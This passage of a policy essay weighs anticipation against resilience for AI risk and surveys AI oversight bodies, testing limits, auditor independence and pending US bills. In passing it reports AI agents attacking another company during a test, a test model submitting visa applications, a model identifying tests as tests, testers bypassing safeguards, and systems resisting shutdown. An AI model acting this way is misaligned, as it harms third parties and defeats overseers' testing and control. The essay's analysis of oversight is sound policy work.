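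Ord reaches the same conclusion and wants institutions that can act without waiting for a disaster. Both arguments are sound about the final catastrophe, but they don't rule out learning from smaller events that resemble it. Bostrom himself noted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. Governments have also learned from a near miss. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line the next year.

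In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They propose a treaty under which countries would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risk, while people keep using today's safe applications. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, so countries would have to agree to it before anyone had seen such a system.

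### Wildavsky's defence of resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distrusted policies of this kind. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to recover. For example, banning a risky drug is anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for a new disease is a form of resilience.

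He mainly criticized what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. This rule keeps out new dangers, but also new ways of reducing old ones. Prediction is expensive too, and money spent on preventing a disaster that was never going to happen can't be spent on one that does happen.

Resilience can avert more damage than prevention when people cannot predict which danger will occur. Suppose a country faces ten possible dangers, equally likely and equally harmful, and exactly one of them will occur. It can afford to prevent three of them, or it can spend the same money on hospitals, reserves and repair crews that would halve the damage from any of the ten. Prevention would avert 30 per cent of the expected damage, and resilience would avert 50 per cent. If forecasters could narrow the list to four, preventing three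 of those would avert 75 per cent. Wildavsky accordingly thought prevention made sense where people could predict a danger well and knew how to stop it.

The example changes if one of the ten dangers would leave nobody to treat and nothing to repair. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people who believe the slightest error could cause a catastrophe need to anticipate difficulties they couldn't recover from. Wildavsky did not think nuclear power was such a case. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter about the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

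Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* similarly argues that restricting AI might deprive humanity of tools against other threats, such as a system that could rapidly design a vaccine against a new virus. This is a real drawback, and the delay calculation applies to it as well. If advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by 0.1 percentage points a year, postponing it for ten years would leave those risks about one percentage point higher in total. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI itself by more than that. Nobody knows either number, but a finite delay would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than an irreversible disaster, which would eliminate them all.

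### Resilience applied to AI

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their policy for AI on resilience. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and are careful with important decisions. They think estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too weakly grounded to guide policy, since there is no set of similar past events and no precise model. They therefore want governments to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

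Narayanan and Kapoor divide these measures into four groups. Three of them should help whatever AI turns out to be like:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building up technical expertise in government and making developers disclose more
- setting up early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group of policies in "AI as Normal Technology" includes encouraging competition, releasing powerful models openly and having several regulators instead of one. The paper recommends these policies cautiously because they could make a superintelligence harder to control, and it advises governments to be ready to change course.

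The main opponents of Narayanan and Kapoor want nonproliferation, or limits on who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the knowledge is already widespread and that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. They add that relying on a few models would create single points of failure, as in the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one malicious program could infect them all. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that restrictions would gain at most a few months before others had the same capabilities. To prevent biological attacks, they would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also stop an attacker who hadn't used AI.

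Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the same essay that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a serious weakness in a policy that depends on preparation, because a resilience plan gives no protection if nobody funds it.

Resilience also helps little after an irreversible loss, so the case for relying on it depends heavily on how likely such a loss is. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong goal a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. They argue that a system that took orders so literally would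 fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes both the timescale and the idea of setting speculative risks aside. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to buy official AI tools, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study the paper cites were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies face even fewer obstacles to using AI in their own research. The group expects this to start a loop in which AI systems help build better ones ever faster, beginning within two to ten years.

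Narayanan and Kapoor compare speculative risks to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled out an impact. But the comparison also weakens their argument, because astronomers took the 2 per cent seriously while still uncertain and had seven years to find out. Research on AI might not give an answer in time. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported.

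The two camps still agree on a good deal. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which they wrote together, supports transparency, auditing and a government able to track what companies are building. Those measures would be useful at either speed. Open models and limits on development are harder to decide, because a policy that suits one future could be harmful in the other.

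### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

The argument so far has assumed that an AI catastrophe would come as a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and cites Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". On this hypothesis, a superintelligence would gain control of one essential system after another, and each gain would make it harder to stop.

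In her accumulative alternative, many AI systems each do limited damage. These harms interact and leave society less able to absorb shocks, until an event it could once have survived brings it down. In her example, set in 2040, years of fake news, job losses and mass surveillance have left people distrustful and markets unstable. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

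One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that the result would be irreversible. Countries used the same connections to share vaccine research, and most economies recovered. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose priorities resemble hers, think accumulating harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

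Accumulative risks leave much more room for correction. Fraud, blackouts and lost jobs produce victims who can complain, and a government can change one rule at a time, as it did with petrol. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to watch different sectors for these risks and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She wants central control of advanced AI to deal with decisive risks, similar to controls on nuclear weapons. Decisive risks have to be corrected before anyone builds or releases the dangerous system.

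Even accumulative risks leave limited time for correction. Nobody knows where the point of collapse is, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work. Some of the damage would also make correction harder. People who no longer trust any news source can't agree on what is going wrong, so they are less likely to demand the right fix.

### How countries saved the ozone layer

The damage to the ozone layer was slow enough to correct but could have become very hard to reverse. It began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, helped develop them in 1928 as a safe fluid for refrigerators. They don't burn and aren't poisonous, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

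In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields life from most of that light:

$$\mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_3} \to \mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O} \to \mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_2}$$

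The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The prediction rested on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, and nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, much as Kehoe had promised for lead.

American consumers acted before the federal government did. Sunstein reports that they cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. Spray cans accounted for about half of the country's CFC use, and people could easily switch to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. Oregon passed the first state ban in 1975. The next year the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, found the theory that CFCs destroy ozone broadly right and estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy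 about 7 per cent of it. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps.

Public pressure had worked early, before the evidence was complete, but mainly on the product that people could see and easily replace. Few shoppers knew about the CFCs in foam or in the fluids that cleaned electronic parts. Use in these products grew, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. Scientists had also become less worried. The academy's estimate of the eventual loss rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

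In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Models had predicted nothing like it. Scientists still disputed the cause in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Within weeks of the signing, scientists reported aircraft measurements that strongly implicated chlorine.

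The negotiators had arranged for regular scientific reviews, so they could tighten the treaty without starting again. A review in 1988 found that ozone was also falling over the populated north, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer ones. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

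Consumers deserve credit for the first cuts in CFC use, but the Montreal Protocol, which came 13 years after the first warning, owed more to atmospheric scientists, diplomats and companies that could sell substitutes. Recovery is much slower because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, CFC use kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

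The world was also lucky that industry chose compounds of chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that it could have chosen compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. There might then have been an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, before scientists understood the danger, and the same institutions reacting at the same speed would have acted too late.

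### Germany's nuclear exit

Public pressure can also arrive quickly and reduce the wrong risk. Germans had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, and a 2002 law limited how long reactors could run. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended those limits. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors shut down temporarily, and large protests followed. That summer, parliament voted overwhelmingly to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by 2022.

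Experts were involved, but their advice was mixed. The government's reactor safety commission found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power cuts. A separate ethics commission, whose members included scientists, churchmen and a sociologist, recommended closing all the German plants within a decade.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the reactor closures. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly operating records from power plants to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open, then compared the predictions with what happened. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They then estimated how much pollution the extra coal produced, how many people that pollution killed, and the monetary value of those deaths and the other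 effects.

The total came to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year and a higher total of about $12 billion, with more than 70 per cent of it from deaths. These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile.

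By a rough calculation, the accident risk at the reactors Germany closed was less than a tenth of what would have justified the expense of closing them. The Japanese government has put the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, so suppose that a German accident would cost €200 billion. Spending €3 billion a year to prevent one would be justified only if the closed reactors had at least a 1.5 per cent chance of such an accident each year. By 2011 the world had seen two disasters on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed by the end of 2017 would have had a yearly chance of about 0.13 per cent. Someone who thinks that emptying a whole region is more than eleven times as bad as its cost in money could still support the exit, but few people in the debate defended it in those terms.

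There are good objections to the estimate. Some of the reactors would have closed anyway under the 2002 law, so part of the cost comes from that law and not from the reaction to Fukushima. The estimate also assumes that the exit did not change the amount of wind and solar power. Supporters of the exit argue that it strengthened the political case for renewables, and if they are right, the exit should get credit for some of the coal that those renewables replaced. The money value of the deaths is also disputable, because many people who die from air pollution are old, and counting lost years of life would give a smaller figure.

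These objections could shrink the cost considerably, but they don't explain why Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants. Both were running in 2011, and coal was killing people every year. A nuclear accident happens at a known place and time, while coal's victims are as hard to identify as those of leaded exhaust. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that biases of this kind played a part, and want the public and policymakers to know more about the health effects of air pollution. In 2020, nine years after the vote on nuclear power, Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038.

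## Who would hold expert authority over AI

Public pressure may come too late for the worst risks from AI, which strengthens the case for letting experts act early. Governments already employ people who test frontier models, but most of these testers can only advise. The company that built the model usually decides what to do about the results.

### Testers who can't refuse a model

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to a government department and has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom used to work for AI companies. No law requires companies to give the institute access to their models, but several have agreed to share new ones, often before release. Its testers ask a model expert-written questions, set it practical tasks such as breaking into a mock computer network, and try to get round its safeguards. They then tell the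 company what they found, and the company can fix the faults, delay the release or go ahead anyway.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The developers may have had their own reasons for improving the safeguards, so the institute can't claim all the credit.

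The American equivalent is a small division of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2025 its staff found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. Advice was enough because the repair was easy and OpenAI wanted it too. Advice is much less effective when following it would mean shelving a product while a rival releases one.

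CAISSI has since become a good example of how easily a government can weaken an expert body. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials will answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

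Supporters of the move say it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect while the center isn't publishing, and outsiders can't check the center's track record. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A law would make the center harder to abolish, though it wouldn't by itself protect the director's job.

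In October Scale AI, a private company that prepares data for AI developers, published a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge that it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025. An agency with little money will tend to rely on partners that have a stake in the results, though this test may be good, and other chemists can criticise it because it is public.

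The *International AI Safety Report* has even less power. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field. For the first full edition, in January 2025, he led 96 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. They summarised the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, but deliberately made no policy recommendations. They also described where they disagreed, which helps ministers judge whether one outspoken professor speaks for the field. But they do not test models themselves and mostly depend on what companies and other researchers publish.

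### Europe's power to restrict a model

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and had more than 125 staff by 2025, only some of whom work on model safety. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

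Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and get access to the model to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million.

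A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the office. Its members must be independent of AI developers, and they can send the office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. The commissioners make the final decision, and they also negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The panel's independence therefore protects the quality of its warnings more than the quality of the Commission's decisions.

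The office's reach is also limited. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market and largely exempts research and testing done before then. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it in its laboratories in California. If the danger comes from a model doing AI research inside the company that built it, a sales ban in Europe may do very little to reduce that danger.

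### What the tests can settle

Even a body with good staff and full access may not be able to say whether a model is safe. Suppose that a model takes some harmful action once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who run 1,000 tasks have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

If a model takes a harmful action in about one of every 10,000 tasks and customers give it a million tasks a day, it will take that action about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their odds of finding such behaviour by concentrating on situations where they expect trouble, but they have to think of those situations first. Models can also behave differently under test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model often produced text identifying an artificial test as a test, which makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring.

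Tests are much better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One success shows that a model can break into a network, while a failure may only mean that the tester gave up too soon. Tests are therefore more useful to an official who needs grounds for stopping a model than to a company or minister who wants to know that a release is safe.

The decision to stop a model also depends on values. Suppose that a suspension would cost *C* and a catastrophe would cost *H*. An official who cares only about average outcomes should suspend the model if the suspension would avoid a catastrophe whose probability is greater than

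$$p = \frac{C}{H}$$

If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and the official uses the Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million for each death prevented, *H* is $132 billion. A suspension costing $1 billion would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.8 per cent, and one costing $10 billion at about 8 per cent. Someone who gives extra weight to large disasters would act at a lower probability in both cases. Experts can estimate the inputs, but a legislature should choose among these thresholds.

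### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred seeking promises from AI companies to giving them orders. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for artificial intelligence in general, so it covers far more than the hypothetical systems that researchers call superintelligence. In an executive order the same day, he told federal agencies to use the term where the law allows.

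Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it as well
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole arrangement

The accord creates no legal duty and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

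CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the minimum standards they should check against are settled. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they recognise the need for auditing standards. If the forum writes those standards alone, the companies will be audited against rules they wrote themselves.

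The accord closely resembles the controls on company accounts that American law tightened after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep its client happy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put independent directors in charge of choosing the auditor and banned auditors from selling most other services to companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect auditors and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts. The accord has similar directors and auditors but no comparable inspectors or penalties.

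### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

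All four leaders trained as lawyers, and none is an AI researcher. Clayton has an engineering degree, helped start a law firm's cybersecurity practice, and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Michael was Uber's chief business officer and that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. The firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, which both signed the accord.

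These backgrounds would be a poor qualification for judging a model's biological knowledge. They are more reasonable for people who coordinate agencies and commission advice, so much depends on whom they ask. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force, at its first meeting on 15 October, commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members Trump appointed to the council in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies signed the accord and would have to operate under any rules that followed from the report. Both men know a great deal about AI, but Goldman's test of interests counts heavily against letting them judge its risks.

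UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relays that the White House had released no official details of the Force's powers when newspapers obtained a copy of its charter. Under the reported charter, the Force will consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. It has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the consequences of too much regulation. Gold counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption on 15 October, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027.

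The Force has already tried instructing companies without a rule that requires them to comply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Yet the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so companies still have no clear federal deadline for reporting. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton told CNBC the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Those agencies can act if a company breaks an existing law, for instance by deceiving customers about its safety practices, but not simply because a model is dangerous.

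Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows the model from finance, where a private body called FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. But most of FINRA's rules need approval from the SEC, which can also overturn its penalties. Congress gave the SEC both powers. A self-regulatory organisation for AI would lack this oversight unless it also had a public supervisor.

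Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complains that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. This is fair as a description of its legal position, since the president can dissolve it or ignore its report. The Force hardly meets the definitions used for technocracy, because political appointees run it and others supply the technical knowledge.

### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

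An independent evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that tests its models or audits its safety practices. Governments can leave some of the testing to these evaluators instead of competing with the industry for staff. The arrangement works only if evaluators can report problems without suffering for it.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on smoke particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

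The researchers changed the rules for about half of the factories, chosen at random. They assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid a bonus for accuracy. Auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

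The researchers made all of these changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. It also depended on a second technician being able to repeat a measurement at the same chimney. Random assignment would still remove an AI auditor's reason to please the client. But two AI evaluators may disagree because they used different tests, so AI audits probably also need agreed tests before anyone can catch a careless one.

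In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The evaluators could examine models long before release and see how staff respond to a warning. This would fill a gap in most testing schemes, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's model applied for visas during tests, not after a public launch.

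Banks have had embedded examiners for decades, and evaluators embedded in AI companies could repeat the examiners' mistakes. After the financial crisis, the New York branch of the Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks they supervised and feared to speak up. One person told him that the capture set in within three weeks. Moving evaluators between companies every few years would help, as the NRC does with the inspectors it stations at reactors. A duty to report to someone outside the company would also help, because an evaluator who can only complain to the host has little more independence than an employee.

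Evaluators who take no fees can still depend on the companies they evaluate. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it has used free model access and computing credits from those companies, and a company could respond to a harsh report by not inviting it back.

A company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. An audit law such as Illinois's removes that option for the companies it covers, but a duty to have an audit doesn't make the auditor independent. Two Californian bills took different approaches to that problem. One of them, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This would have given developers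 a strong reason to seek certification, and an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient body. The attorney general could have revoked a body's licence, but would first have had to notice that its standards were slipping.

AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. The register would help outsiders compare auditors' records, but a company could still choose the most lenient auditor on it. Neither approach goes as far as the Gujarat experiment, in which the client had no say in who audited it.

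### What Congress could authorise

Several members of Congress want officials to be able to stop a model. The table shows the position in late 2026 and relies mainly on *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; the bill also requires incident reports, audits and safety assessments | Can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | In the House since June 2026, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties |
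| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | Certain catastrophic incidents caused by an AI system | Can order a shutdown, which companies must be technically able to carry out | Ted Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Congress, until a new agency exists | Whether a system meets the bill's definition | Bars the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development | In both houses since September 2026 |
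| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Congress, until federal safeguards exist | Whether a model can improve itself | Prohibits such models, with criminal penalties for some employees | Planned |

The proposals differ most in what happens when the danger is uncertain. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can carry on until the secretary finds an imminent danger, so the government has to make the case. This is a milder version of the position Robert Kehoe defended for lead, because the secretary could act on a prediction, which Kehoe's rule would not have allowed. But it is hard to show that a danger is imminent when nobody can say when it will occur.

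Under the Sanders–Casar bill, advanced development stops until the new agency is ready. This is closer to the thalidomide case, in which the company had to wait as long as Frances Kelsey was unsatisfied. A pause protects better against an irreversible mistake but sacrifices much more if the danger turns out to be small. It also gives opponents of AI in Congress a reason to refuse to fund the agency, since that would prolong the pause.

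The Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the ban could cover products already on sale, since programmers now use AI models to speed up AI research. If a system had to meet every criterion, a company might argue that its system is exempt because it fails one. An expert agency could refine the definition, but no such agency would exist during the pause.

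Lieu's bill applies only after harm has occurred. It would help if an AI system were damaging hospitals or power grids and someone could still turn it off. It would do little against a catastrophe that was over before officials could meet, or against a stolen copy of a system running on a computer the company didn't control.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a lighter scheme, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent, leading the work of testing and verifying models. Khanna has also called for a body like the nuclear regulator, which would have to approve a system before it ran. Nuclear regulators license designs that stay much the same for decades, whereas AI companies change their models every few months. An AI licence might therefore have to cover the company's methods and computing sites, with a new review when a model's abilities increase sharply.

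The FRONTIER Act may change the most. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would also narrow the bill's preemption, so that federal law would displace only weaker state laws. States could then keep stricter rules in case a federal regulator did nothing.

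Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed before the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Pay, access and the next government

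Money is the most obvious obstacle to competent public bodies. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. OpenAI's stock awards alone reportedly averaged about $1.5 million an employee in 2025. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computing. The British institute has nevertheless recruited well-known researchers, so some people will accept lower pay for interesting work and a public purpose. Special pay scales would attract more candidates and cost very little compared with what the companies spend.

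Officials recruited from AI companies bring current knowledge, but also friendships, shares and hopes of returning. A strict ban on such ties, like the one for the EU's scientific panel, excludes many of the people who have trained a frontier model. A workable compromise is to make officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about former employers, and to have people with no industry ties review their conclusions. This would not resolve Weyl's subtler worry that specialists come to share the same assumptions.

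Dependence on the companies' data is harder to fix with money. When access is voluntary, the company decides which version testers see and for how long. The EU's right to demand documents and access is the most direct remedy, and incident reports would help with problems that appear later. The US government also has some information of its own. OpenAI argued in *a blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) that no private firm could match the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published this the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders. OpenAI had an interest in how Congress responded, but its argument is right, because a private auditor usually can't check a model's advice on weapons against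 secret research.

Ordinary rulemaking is so slow that a model may be obsolete before a rule about it takes effect. Emergency orders and continuous monitoring by evaluators would allow a faster response. But an official who can halt a company's main product overnight could also use that threat to punish a political opponent. Requiring written reasons and a quick court review would limit this abuse while still letting officials act before the review.

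The hardest obstacle in the United States may be reversal by the next government. After *Slaughter*, members of a new AI commission probably could not count on protection from dismissal, even if Congress modelled it on the nuclear regulator. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to a cabinet secretary instead of relying on such protection, but a president who wants AI companies to move fast can choose a secretary who never issues an order. Congress could make inaction more visible by requiring the testers to send their findings to its committees and the secretary at the same time. A president could still dismiss the testers, but could not quietly ignore a warning that Congress had already received.

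## What public pressure has changed in AI policy

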